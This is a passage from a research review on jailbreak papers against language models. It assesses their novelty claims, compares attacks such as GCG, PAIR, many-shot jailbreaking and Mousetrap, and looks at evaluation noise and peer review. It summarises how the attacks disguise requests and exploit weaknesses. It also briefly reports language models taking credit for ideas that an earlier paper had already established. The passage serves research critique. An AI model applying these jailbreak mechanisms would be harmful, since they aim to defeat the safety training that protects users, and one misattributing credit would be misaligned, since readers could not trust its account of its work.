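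The figure does show that the code for running a jailbreak experiment is mostly the same from paper to paper, and that the part specific to each attack is usually short. Half of the 26 attacks need fewer than about 430 lines. A short program can still contain a new idea, and the core of DeepInception takes 18 lines.

For three of the attacks, Fang and colleagues also counted the lines of core logic, separate from the surrounding code, before and after the rebuild. DeepInception stayed at 18 lines, ReNeLLM went from 218 to 202, and QueryAttack went from 938 to 810. The rebuilt programs as a whole were 58% shorter than the originals, so most of the saving came from the surrounding code. If the attacks had shared much of their core logic, more of it could have moved into the library. This suggests that the attacks share little of their core logic, but the evidence is weak because it comes from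 three examples and a library designed mainly for the surrounding code.

The rebuilt attacks also scored close to the published success rates, so the framework seems to have preserved what makes each one work. The researchers rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code, and the average success rate was 86.3% with it and 66.5% without it. They concluded that the code mostly settled small implementation choices and did not add new mechanisms. If such choices make a difference of about 20 points, a 20-point gap between two named attacks need not mean that one is based on a better idea.

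The most useful part of the study for counting ideas is its classification of attacks by how they search for a prompt and how they disguise the request. An attack may build a single prompt, try many random versions, adapt using its own records but not the target's answers, or adapt using those answers. It may disguise the request by rewording it, wrapping it in a story, role or document, expressing it in a formal language such as code, or obscuring it so that the model has to reconstruct it. Some attacks combine several disguises. The table shows where each of the 26 attacks falls.

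| Search | Rewording | Story, role or document | Formal language | Obscured text | Several disguises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Many random versions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapts without the target's answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts using the target's answers | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 26 attacks fill 12 of the 20 cells, and 18 of them use one of two disguises. The cell with five attacks in the bottom row contains PAIR, TAP (Tree of Attacks) and three others from 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues found a similar concentration using a different scheme, with 23 of 34 named attacks in three of seven classes.

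There are likely more than 12 distinct attacks. Mousetrap and one version of JAIL-CON share a cell because both obscure the request and try many random versions. But against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and JAIL-CON never did. This suggests that they exploit somewhat different weaknesses, so the cells are too coarse to count as attack families. The sample also leaves out GCG and the many methods that descend from it, because it covers only text attacks that need no access to a model's internals, and only papers that report results on one of two standard sets of requests.

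### GCG's descendants on equal terms

*Claudini* (2026) tested 33 existing methods on five open models, giving each method the same computing budget. The methods date from 2019 to 2026, and most are relatives of GCG. The test measured how well each method could force a model to produce a fixed random text, using a loss score in which lower is better.

GCG came eighth, ahead of most of the methods that appeared after it, with a score of 4.43 against 3.23 for the best method. Tuning GCG's settings, without changing the method, improved its score to 3.26. Tuning also helped its rivals, the best of which reached 2.51, so some of the later methods do seem to be real improvements. But a paper that compared its own tuned method with GCG's default settings could report a gain as large as the gap between GCG and the best untuned method here, and much of that gain would come from tuning. The researchers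 similarly warn that comparisons with untuned methods "risk overstating the novelty of the contribution".

The test favors general-purpose search. The researchers removed components that only help with jailbreaking, such as those that steer a model away from refusing, so a low rank here does not show that a method is a weak jailbreak. The test also compares only results, so two methods with equal scores may work differently.

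Jia, Pang and colleagues gave the name I-GCG to their refinement of GCG. *Claudini* uses "I-GCG" for another group's method and calls that refinement MC-GCG. The I-GCG results in the two papers are therefore for different attacks.

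## Do claims to be the first attack of a kind hold up?

Iyer and colleagues counted attacks by how authors described them, so their figures don't establish whether a particular attack came first. That would require comparing a paper with its closest predecessors and checking the dates, and nobody seems to have published such an audit for jailbreak papers. The closest is Iyer and colleagues' own check, which corrected 33 claims to novelty but mostly caught errors in their data. The papers below have dates and rivals that are fairly easy to establish. They illustrate how such claims succeed or fail, but not how often.

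### Why researchers want to be first

Machine learning researchers value novelty highly. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, analyzed highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, and identified 67 values that the papers appeal to. Performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the 100 papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Building on past work was second and novelty sixth. These papers were among the most cited of their years, so ordinary papers may differ. But three researchers also found novelty among ten common values in a less selective sample, the 100 computer science abstracts they read for *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025).

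*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) points out that nearly every call for papers mentions novelty, but the word is "rarely if ever precisely defined". Its author suspects that most people take it to mean a new algorithm or model, which discourages researchers who want to learn something from known methods. Researchers who have to meet this undefined standard have an obvious reason to claim to be the first.

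Papers can sound more or less novel than they are. The Illinois News Bureau reports on a study by a researcher named Lee that covered more than 106,000 papers. Lee notes that some authors describe highly original work modestly while others make bold claims for small steps. Outside computer science, the phrases "the first" and "to the best of our knowledge" had been growing steadily more common in ecology journals by 2021.

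### What each qualifier does

A claim to be first is more likely to be true, but less informative, when its category is narrower, as with PAIR's claim about Gemini-Pro. The first jailbreak of any kind would also be the first on its target model and the first in its language. But an attack can be the first on one model, in one language, or to use images, speech or a particular kind of software without being the first jailbreak.

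Some claims have almost no qualifiers. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) claims to explore "a new paradigm of adversarial attack on LLMs". This is very broad, but it would be hard to disprove because "paradigm" has no agreed meaning.

In *A Mousetrap*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2025) call their Mousetrap attack "the first jailbreak attack targeting LRMs". An LRM is a large reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A single earlier jailbreak on such a model would refute this claim. In the introduction, they also call the work "an initial exploration into jailbreaks on LRMs", which could be true even if there were several earlier attacks.

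Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call their dataset, MultiJail, "the first multilingual jailbreak dataset" in the introduction to *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Their list of contributions adds "manually-created", and a later section has the most cautious version: "To the best of our knowledge, this is the first multilingual jailbreak dataset available." "Manually-created" excludes datasets that relied on translation software, and "available" excludes unreleased ones.

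The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" limits a claim to be first to the papers the authors had read, rather than to a narrower category of attack. An earlier paper can't refute such a claim and can only suggest that the authors didn't search very hard. *Prevalence of the Statement “to Our Knowledge” and Similar Paraphrases*, a study of biomedical papers, observes that authors often use such phrases in place of a literature search, and that readers cannot reproduce the claim or hold anyone to account for it. The phrase would be more useful if authors explained where and when they had searched.

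Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, come closer to doing so. They call their test set, XSafety, "the first multilingual safety benchmark for LLMs", without hedging. They also explain that they reviewed existing safety benchmarks from several fields, and they list their criteria for choosing among them. They did the review to find material to translate, but it also gave them a good chance of noticing an existing multilingual benchmark.

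A narrow claim can still be informative if the qualifier identifies something that defenders would have to handle differently. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents "a novel threat" that makes a model's reasoning harmful while leaving its final answer unchanged. This excludes any attack that alters the answer, so the claim is easier to support than Yao and colleagues' was a year earlier. The distinction still matters to developers, because a filter that checks only final answers would miss the problem.

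Critical studies make the same kind of claim. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the code behind tests of language model safety and calls itself "the first systematic measurement study and statistical analysis of LLM safety benchmark repositories". That may well be true. The claim is about as narrow as those in papers that propose attacks, since "systematic" excludes informal checks and "repositories" excludes studies of the tests themselves.

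### Six claims checked by date

The table covers six claims. The last column uses the scale set out earlier, from a new weakness (step 1) to a higher score (step 5).

| Paper | Posted | Claim | Closest earlier work | Credited? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Start of October 2023 | First multilingual safety benchmark for language models | A Chinese safety benchmark from 2023 | Yes | Holds; step 4 |
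| Yong and colleagues | October 3, 2023 | Discovery of weaknesses across languages | *Jailbroken*, July 2023 | Yes | Mostly holds; step 4 |
| Deng and colleagues | October 10, 2023 | First multilingual jailbreak dataset | XSafety, about a week earlier | No | Depends on definitions; step 4 |
| Wei, Wang and colleagues | October 2023 | New paradigm of attack | Rao and colleagues, earlier in 2023 | Not in the related-work section | Overstated; step 2 at most |
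| *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) | April 2024 | Attack newly feasible with long inputs | Wei, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Holds; step 4 |
| Yao and colleagues | February 2025 | First jailbreak on reasoning models | ActorAttack, 2024 | Yes | Fails as written; step 4 |

### Three papers on languages in ten days

In early October 2023 three groups posted papers showing that chatbots give more unsafe answers in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues translated 2,800 test prompts into nine other languages. ChatGPT's answers were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the others. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, only three of which overlapped with Wang's. With translation alone, the share of unsafe answers from ChatGPT rose from 0.6% in English to 10.2% on average. The third paper was Yong and colleagues'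 study of GPT-4.

The groups almost certainly worked independently. Deng and colleagues also tested a jailbreak prompt, chosen because it had the most votes on a public website on September 1. Yong and colleagues looked up the same prompt there on September 12, so both projects were under way weeks before any of the papers appeared. Deng's group had to commission and check 2,835 human translations, which would have been difficult in the week after the other two papers came out.

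All three came after *Jailbroken*, in which Wei and colleagues had already listed translation. Yong and colleagues write that "we discover cross-lingual vulnerabilities", which is a little strong given that list, but they do credit *Jailbroken*. They also mention earlier jailbreaks that mixed languages or asked the model to act as a translator. They added a measurement across twelve languages, and the paper as a whole gives a fair picture of its originality.

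Yong and colleagues write that the other two papers appeared shortly after their own, but Wang and colleagues' paper has a lower arXiv number, so it reached arXiv first. Yong and colleagues may have released their work elsewhere before that, or noticed Wang's paper later.

Wang and colleagues' claim to the first multilingual safety benchmark holds up against both rivals. It also depends on the words "for LLMs", because collections of toxic comments in several languages existed by 2020 for training and testing software that flags such comments. Most of XSafety is a translation of an existing Chinese benchmark, which Wang and colleagues credit. Its novelty is in the languages, so it is a step-4 contribution.

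Whether MultiJail was the first multilingual jailbreak dataset depends on definitions. XSafety came out about a week earlier, is nine times as large, and includes a section of instructions designed to manipulate the model. Deng and colleagues' claim holds if a "safety benchmark" is not a "jailbreak dataset", or if XSafety does not count as manually created because its translators corrected output from Google Translate. Both datasets include Bengali, and neither distinction would matter much to someone trying to make a model safer in that language.

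Deng and colleagues' failure to mention the other two papers is harder to excuse than their claim to be first. A gap of one week explains why their first version would not mention them, but their March 2024 version, which cites a paper from December 2023, still mentions neither.

### From a few examples to hundreds

Wei, Wang and colleagues fill a prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. They report an 81% success rate on GPT-4. In their theory, a model's answers are a mixture of safe and harmful ones, and each example shifts the balance. If their assumptions are right, the number of examples an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the harmful share shrinks. The theory also supports a defense in which examples of refusals make the model safer.

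Rao and colleagues had proposed jailbreaking with examples earlier in 2023. Wei, Wang and colleagues' related-work section covers prompts found by optimization, handwritten templates and encoded requests, but no earlier attack that used examples. The section also discusses attacks from 2024, so they updated it after the first version. If attacks by example form a separate family, it was new in 2023, but Rao and colleagues have the better claim to having introduced it. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the theory and the defense, and "a new paradigm" describes neither well.

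*Many-shot Jailbreaking* increased the number of examples from a handful to hundreds. The preprint, from researchers at Anthropic and several universities, states that the attack "extends the concept of few-shot jailbreaking" and cites both earlier groups. The conference version (Anil et al., 2024) calls the attack "newly feasible" because developers had recently begun to offer models that accept much longer inputs. Anyone can check this claim, since a prompt with hundreds of examples would not have fitted into most earlier chatbots. Unlike a bare claim to be first, it also explains why nobody had done it before.

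The attack ranks at step 4 of the scale because it applies a known weakness to a new kind of model. This undersells the paper a little, because the five steps rank only attacks, and Anil et al. also found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law as the number of examples grows. Under the theory of Wei, Wang and colleagues, the remaining gap between the model and a fully harmful one should close exponentially, which is much faster. The power law gives defenders information that the theory did not, though it doesn't refute the theory, because the two papers don't measure quite the same quantity.

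### Attacks on reasoning models

Yao and colleagues claim in their abstract that Mousetrap is the first jailbreak attack targeting reasoning models. But their related-work section reports that ActorAttack, a 2024 jailbreak that works over several turns of conversation, targeted OpenAI's o1, one of the first large reasoning models. They set it aside because its inventors did not focus on the model's reasoning abilities. That distinction is fair, but the abstract leaves it out. "The first jailbreak designed to exploit a model's reasoning" would have expressed it.

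Even the narrower claim would have been open to dispute. The reference list of *BrainwashedLLM* (2026) includes a July 2024 jailbreak that exploits language models' ability to reason, although its title does not single out reasoning models. The list also includes H-CoT, an attack on o1 and other reasoning models, which was posted to arXiv a few days before Mousetrap. In January 2025, OpenAI had published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which describes a failure specific to such models. They sometimes get stuck in unproductive loops of thought, and attacks succeeded more often when a model had spent unusually long thinking.

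Yao and colleagues also use the term "reasoning model" loosely. Their targets include a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, but Anthropic did not release a Claude model with a separate reasoning mode until late February 2025.

Mousetrap adds something by chaining together several ways of disguising a request, most of them known, which the model has to undo one by one. On a set of especially harmful requests, its average number of successes against o1-mini reached 6.3 in ten tries with three links in the chain. It fell with four or five links because the model could no longer work out the original request, which suggests that the attack depends on the model's reasoning ability. But Yao and colleagues explain its success by the two weaknesses described in *Jailbroken*, so its main novelty is the type of model it targets.

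*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (October 2025) claims to reveal "a new vulnerability in large reasoning models", which would be step 1. This claim is harder to judge. The attack's name closely resembles the full title of H-CoT, which begins "Hijacking the chain-of-thought safety reasoning mechanism" as cited in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). However, the two AutoDANs showed that attacks with similar names can work differently. The paper claims that long reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse. OpenAI had published a hint of this in January, but it also found that more reasoning made models more robust on average, so a reliable way of producing the opposite effect would be a real advance. The attack looks more like a new family, step 2, than a weakness nobody had described.

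### Coincidence, ignorance and overstatement

A claim to be first can fail because two groups had the same idea at once, because the authors missed an earlier paper, or because they knew of it and claimed to be first anyway. A list of dates doesn't show which of these happened, and each explanation needs different evidence.

Two papers are more likely to share an idea by coincidence if they appeared close together and there is some sign that both projects had started before either was published. The September website visits are such a sign for the papers on languages. Differences in design are also evidence of coincidence, since a group that copied an idea in a hurry would probably not have recruited its own translators. Mousetrap and H-CoT appeared only days apart, so they are probably another coincidence.

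A claim to be first is easiest to show as overstated when the paper itself discusses the earlier work. Yao and colleagues' claim fails because of ActorAttack, which they describe in their paper. It also fails for an unrelated reason, a coincidental overlap with H-CoT.

Ignorance of earlier work is the hardest thing to prove. A missing citation may mean that the authors never saw the earlier paper, thought it irrelevant, or preferred not to mention it. An innocent explanation becomes less likely over time, especially if the authors revise their paper without adding the citation, as Deng and colleagues did. Even then, the evidence shows only that they had an opportunity to correct the record. It is equally uncertain why Wei, Wang and colleagues don't mention Rao.

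Authors who know about an earlier paper may still not credit it properly. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research proposals written by language models. It gave the models an earlier paper that had already established the proposal's central idea, then had people read 175 of the results. In 137 of them the model recognized that the paper was relevant, but in only 61 did it correctly credit the paper with the idea. In 71 proposals the model claimed some other detail as its contribution, but the earlier paper already covered 37 of those details, and only 24 clearly survived the comparison. Human authors may behave differently, but the experiment shows why an audit of reference lists alone would miss a lot. The audit would also have to check who gets credit for the idea and whether what remains is new.

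Software could do some of this work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests ClaimNov, a tool that checks a proposal one claim at a time, so that one disputed claim does not lead it to reject the whole proposal. It rejected 3% of the proposals based on papers that ICLR had accepted. In its best configuration, it both accepted the proposal and named the earlier paper that a reviewer had identified in 36% of cases, compared with 31% for a rival tool. An audit of jailbreak papers that relied on ClaimNov alone would probably miss the closest predecessor more often than not.

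## What do related-work sections and comparisons leave out?

A reference list shows which papers the authors cite, but not whether they describe those papers fairly or test against them. A jailbreak paper can leave out earlier work in four ways, and each needs a different check.

### Four omissions

An uncited forerunner is an earlier work with the same idea that the new paper never mentions. A likely case is Rao and colleagues' attack by example, which the related-work section of Wei, Wang and colleagues leaves out. Readers who know both papers can easily spot such an omission, but it can last for years because it is nearly impossible to notice from one paper alone.

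Authors can also cite a forerunner but describe it as different in kind, as Yao and colleagues did with ActorAttack. Such a difference may not matter to someone defending a model. For example, an attack that doesn't need a person to write the prompt saves effort, but it may exploit the same weakness as one that does.

A paper can mention a closely competing method in its text but leave it out of the results table, as the PAIR paper does. Readers may still be able to tell where the idea came from, but only a new experiment can show how much the new method improves on the competing one.

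The fourth omission is prior art outside academia, mostly prompts that users posted on forums and social media. Such prompts are hard to cite well because their authors often use pseudonyms, and posts get copied, edited and deleted.

### What conferences excuse

Conferences have different rules on concurrent work, and these allow some omissions. The table gives the rules for ICLR, NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

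| Venue | Window | Preprints | What authors may skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2026 | Published on or after July 24, 2025, two months before the deadline | Never require a comparison | Comparing; citing is "strongly encouraged" |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after March 1, 2026 | Same rule as published papers | Reviewers will not reject a paper over the comparison, but authors should still cite and discuss the work |
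| ICML 2026 | Public less than two months before the January 28, 2026 deadline | Left to judgment and the habits of the subfield | Discussing the work at all |
| ACL Rolling Review | Less than three months before the deadline | Same window, with extra leniency for unpublished work | Detailed comparisons that need new experiments or analysis |

Suppose a rival attack appeared on arXiv on December 15, 2025, and no peer-reviewed venue has published it since. Authors submitting to ICML in January could ignore it, because it was only six weeks old. Authors submitting to ACL Rolling Review could skip the detailed comparison until mid-March. NeurIPS would count it as prior work, because it appeared before March 1. But ICLR's next deadline was September 16, 2026, nine months after the attack appeared. If the conference kept its 2026 rule, authors still would not have had to compare their work with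 it.

ICLR's 2026 rule can excuse a paper from comparing itself with a standard baseline. Under that rule, a paper submitted in autumn 2024 could have left out PAIR, because PAIR's conference version did not come out until 2025.

ACL Rolling Review's call for papers and its advice to reviewers differ slightly. The call sets the three-month window for all papers, "whether refereed or not". The advice is more lenient, treating a missing reference as a weakness only if a peer-reviewed venue published the work at least three months before the deadline. A missing preprint belongs under "suggestions", however old it is. When authors revise and resubmit a paper, the window still runs from the original deadline, so if review takes a year, they need not compare the paper with anything from that year.

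NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, so authors who used a recent paper cannot use its date as an excuse. It also treats other submissions by overlapping authors as prior work, to stop researchers from splitting one result into several thin papers. The exemptions limit only what reviewers may hold against a paper. If a rival posted the same attack a month earlier, a claim to be first is wrong even though the authors had no duty to compare.

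### Why baseline tables are hard to trust

Even a table that includes every rival attack may not show which is better. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examined the steps of a typical evaluation and found a source of noise or bias in each.

The sets of test requests are small. Common ones contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only a subset, in one case as few as 40, without always documenting how they chose it. Two papers that name the same set may therefore have tested different requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. By the same kind of calculation, two attacks that each succeed about half the time on separate samples of 50 requests must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes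 an unlikely explanation. With samples of 500, they must differ by about 6 points. Testing both attacks on the same requests usually reduces the gap needed, but many reported improvements are still small by this standard.

Small software choices also affect measured success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. It succeeded 77% of the time with the conversation format that Meta, the model's developer, recommends, 85% with the default format in a popular software library, and 71% when they compressed the model to save memory. Without a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the rate was 47%. A paper that tested GCG in the 71% set-up and an equally good new attack in the 85% set-up would report a 14-point improvement that did not exist.

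Some errors produce no warning. In another test, on a Llama 2 model, mishandling an invisible whitespace character cut GCG's success rate by 28%. Authors have more reason to look for such a bug in their own method than in a rival's. Under the ACL Rolling Review guidelines, reviewers should check whether authors tuned baselines well enough for a fair comparison, but they can rarely tell from a table of scores alone.

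Papers rarely compare attacks at equal effort. Chao and colleagues count queries per success, and by that measure GCG needed more than 25,000 times as many as PAIR. Beyer and colleagues instead count forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model, enough to score a candidate prompt or write one token (a word or part of a word). GCG's default settings take 256,000 forward passes per request, while PAIR takes up to 60,000, not counting the judge's work. GCG therefore takes about four times as many when PAIR uses its whole budget. Both counts are legitimate, since queries matter to someone attacking a commercial service that might notice them, and forward passes matter to someone paying for the computing. But GCG reaches substantial success rates in far fewer steps than its default, so a paper that runs it only at the default makes it look more wasteful than it is.

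A judge's mistakes also inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and an attack makes up to 60 attempts per request, stopping when the judge accepts one. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on about 45% of the requests where every attempt fails. For an attack that submits one finished prompt, the figure is 1%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a sample of successes by hand, as the PAIR paper did with 100 examples.

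Judges also disagree more about some attacks than others. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, assess about 5.3 million answers. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Changing the judge can therefore change how attacks rank, and a new attack can move up a table simply because the chosen judge scores its answers more generously.

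The choice of target can favor one attack too. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also resists AutoDAN fairly well because both attacks push the model toward a fixed opening phrase. PAIR relies much less on such a phrase and still works on R2D2. A comparison on R2D2 alone would therefore make PAIR look far stronger than GCG or AutoDAN.

### Which model did they attack?

The name a paper gives for its target model may not identify the exact model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in which language models were central. Of these, 53 gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. In 34, findings from the tested models were at least partly extended to others without enough evidence. Only about half of the 72 papers study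 the security of language models themselves, so these are not rates for jailbreak papers.

The researchers then measured how much the model version matters. They gave each model a secret to keep and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, divided among 16 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the secret 4.6% of the time and another 16.1%, a difference too large to be chance. Two packaged copies of Llama 2 7B, both compressed to the same degree, gave it up 4.0% and 29.6% of the time. The gaps may differ in size on jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model answers harmful requests, but they show that copying a rival's published score into a new table is risky even when both papers name the same model.

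### How much the noise matters

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. A small test can reveal a large effect without much computing power, which matters to university groups that have little. They note that image generation advanced quickly despite criticism of its standard measures.

The PAIR paper reports a 32-point lead over GCG on Vicuna. With 100 requests per method, the number Beyer and colleagues give for that paper, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 20 to 44 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But GCG's near-perfect score in its own paper would put it ahead of PAIR. If GCG's scores differ because the two papers set up their tests differently, adding more requests would not have fixed the problem.

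### Crediting a forum author

*Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, November 2026) is a good example of how to credit work from outside academia. It is a close reading of ENI LIME, a jailbreak that works by giving the model a persona. Ackles and Whitson name its creator, who publishes as Spiritual Spell, and cite both the prompt and his account of how he developed it. They explain in their ethics section that they named him because he publicly takes credit for the jailbreak and describes his work as jailbreaking research.

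Naming a jailbreak's creator can also lead readers to a working attack. Ackles and Whitson considered this and concluded that publishing would help security researchers more than it would spread the jailbreak, because hobbyists already share such prompts freely but few outsiders study them.

They are equally open about related academic research. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody has examined persona jailbreaks as a relationship between user and model. They then name the closest research, on persuasion, and explain that it treats persuasion as a tactic within a single turn of conversation, a distinction readers can check. Giving credit was easier here than it often is because the jailbreak is the subject of the paper. Researchers who build their own attack from forum prompts have more to lose by saying where the parts came from.

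Conference rules barely cover papers that start from a forum prompt. The closest is ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, under which authors should cite relevant earlier work "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community" and credit anything that influenced them. Authors aren't expected to know about all unpublished work, but someone who started from a forum prompt knew about that prompt. The NeurIPS rules refer to any "paper" that influenced a submission, which, read literally, excludes forum posts.

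### Innocent explanations

Lack of space can excuse a short discussion of a rival paper but not a missing citation, which would take only one line. ICLR and NeurIPS allow nine pages of main text at submission, and ACL Rolling Review allows eight for a long paper, but none of them counts references toward the limit. ICLR and NeurIPS also give accepted papers a tenth page, which leaves room to add work that reviewers pointed out.

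The computation required is a better excuse for leaving a baseline out of a comparison table. Running GCG at its default settings on 100 requests takes about 26 million forward passes for each target model. Beyer and colleagues observe that when one group saves money by testing its own selection of requests, later groups have to rerun every baseline on their own selections, so the field as a whole spends more. Shared toolkits could help, but in their experience researchers avoid them because they are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and maintaining one brings little academic recognition.

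So many papers appear that it is easy to miss one. Iyer and colleagues' collection grew by about three papers a day in early 2026, so roughly 180 could appear within two months. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions, and its organizers say rapid growth in submissions has begun to strain the review system. By ICLR's count, about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author who was also a reviewer. Some of those authors were probably new to the field and less likely to know its older papers.

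Inconsistent names, like the many labels for GCG, make earlier work still harder to find. Even a careful researcher can miss it, particularly if it describes the same idea in different words.

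## How did peer reviewers and critics respond?

Conferences choose peer reviewers for their knowledge of the field, so reviewers are well placed to notice when a paper omits earlier work or inflates a claim. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do. The big security conferences generally keep their reviews private, so outsiders can't look up what the NDSS reviewers thought of *MasterKey*, for example. ICLR, by contrast, posts reviews, authors' replies and decisions on a public website called OpenReview, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

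### What ICLR reviewers complain about

In a Hugging Face dataset of ICLR 2025 submissions, reviewers gave separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, plus an overall rating and their confidence in it. They gave no separate mark for novelty, so anyone interested in novelty has to read the written comments.

Reviewers' complaints about how a paper treats earlier work can be a poor guide to its score. One submission, a system for generating training data, received scores of 5, 6, 6 and 8. The reviewer who gave it 5 listed four related papers it didn't mention, and the reviewer who gave it 8 complained that it wasn't compared with existing methods. A simple count of such complaints would treat these two reviews alike.

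Reviewers know the faults that make jailbreak papers look more novel than they are. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) sorts the weaknesses reviewers mention into categories. Those under novelty include incremental improvement, overclaiming and overlap with prior work. Those under experiments include weak baselines and "unfair comparisons (own method tuned, others not)", the problem *Claudini* found with GCG's default settings. But the categories cover all of machine learning, so they don't show how often reviewers raise these points about jailbreak papers.

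*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist of reviewers' habits that describes a perceived lack of novelty as "one of the most common and critical reasons for rejection" in the reviews it covers, and being the "first" to tackle a problem as a main reason for acceptance. According to the checklist, reviewers also often take the omission of highly relevant papers as an attempt to hide a lack of novelty. If this is accurate, authors face conflicting incentives, because citing the closest earlier paper weakens a claim to be first, while omitting it is risky only if a reviewer knows about it.

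*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) analyzed ICLR 2025 reviews of 182 papers and found that some reviewers gave one verdict on a whole paper's novelty, while others compared each contribution with earlier work. The more detailed approach would suit a paper like the one by Wei, Wang and colleagues, in which the theory and defense were newer than the basic attack. The sample can't show how often reviewers raise novelty, because the researchers selected papers whose reviews used words such as "incremental" and "prior work".

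Software that counts remarks about novelty can also misread them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) extracted such remarks from ICLR 2026 reviews, and a human annotator disputed three of them. Two were not about novelty, and in the third the software had mistaken praise for criticism. One reviewer did praise a paper as "the first work I have seen" to try a particular idea. This has the same weakness as "to the best of our knowledge", since it depends on what the reviewer has read.

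Even an accurate count would rest on the assumption that reviewers form their opinions separately. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how far reviewers of the same ICLR paper repeat one another's criticisms. The overlap was 12.0% for the 2026 conference and rose by 9.3 percentage points for 2027. Alternative analyses gave rises of 8.9 to 10.4 points.

Some overlap is healthy, because two careful reviewers should notice the same missing baseline. But that would not explain such a sudden jump, which may come from reviewers using similar AI tools. Three reviewers who all write "limited novelty" may not have reached that opinion independently.

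An audit of jailbreak submissions would also have to include withdrawn papers. Of the 2026 ICLR submissions with three reviews, 29% were withdrawn or desk-rejected (turned away without a normal decision). Authors who receive harsh comments about novelty may be especially likely to withdraw, so comparing only accepted and rejected papers could miss many of the clearest cases.

The public record of the ICLR 2026 reviews is also a poor source for how authors answered complaints about novelty and whether their answers changed reviewers' minds. On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview had exposed information about authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviews. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was already circulating. In response, the organizers froze the discussion, restored the reviews to an earlier state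 and assigned new area chairs.

### The case against another jailbreak paper

Reviewers judge one paper at a time, so none of them is responsible for the growing number of similar papers. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* is about that growth. It appeared in April 2025 on ICLR Blogposts, the conference's blog track, and was also an ICLR poster that year. Rando writes that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to the large collection of labeled photographs on which research teams competed for years, often for small gains in accuracy.

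Rando argues that an attack is useful if it shows how refusal training fails, so that someone can improve it. He thinks that early attacks such as GCG did this, as did the methods that use one language model to jailbreak another, but that most later papers do not. He says these papers typically claim that some models were vulnerable to method X, and that a modified X does 5% better.

He proposes that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should expose a weakness in a supposedly robust model or defense, using requests that the model's own rules forbid, rather than iterate on known weaknesses. Researchers already know that role-play and encodings work, so he thinks another fictional scenario or encoding adds little. He sees equally little value in showing that a small change revives an attack after a developer has patched it. He also thinks researchers should explore new kinds of systems,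 such as models that take images or act as agents.

Rando doesn't say whether a paper has to meet all of these conditions. Presumably it doesn't, because otherwise a new weakness in an ordinary chatbot would not qualify. On the five-step scale, new weaknesses and new attack families meet his bar, as do new targets if they are different enough. Yong and colleagues' study of low-resource languages probably would not have met it, because it measured a known weakness. A bar based only on new weaknesses would sometimes exclude useful measurements.

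The typical 5% improvement may not be real, since Beyer and colleagues showed that noise can easily produce a gap of that size. Rando complains that researchers learn little from a small gain, and often nobody can tell whether there was a gain at all.

Rando's best evidence that the improvements don't matter is that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG. But they may use it out of habit, or to compare their results with older ones. GCG came eighth in *Claudini*'s comparison, so a defense that withstands it might fail against a stronger successor. In that case, building the successor was useful, and the fault lies with those who keep using the old test. The case for better attacks as testing tools is therefore stronger than Rando allows, though it doesn't justify presenting them as new ideas.

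### Seven attacks that ICLR accepted

ICLR has accepted papers that Rando's bar would probably exclude. The seven papers below each propose an attack and were published at ICLR in 2024 or 2025. The list deliberately includes both papers that mainly offer a stronger attack and papers that offer something more, so it does not show which kind is more common.

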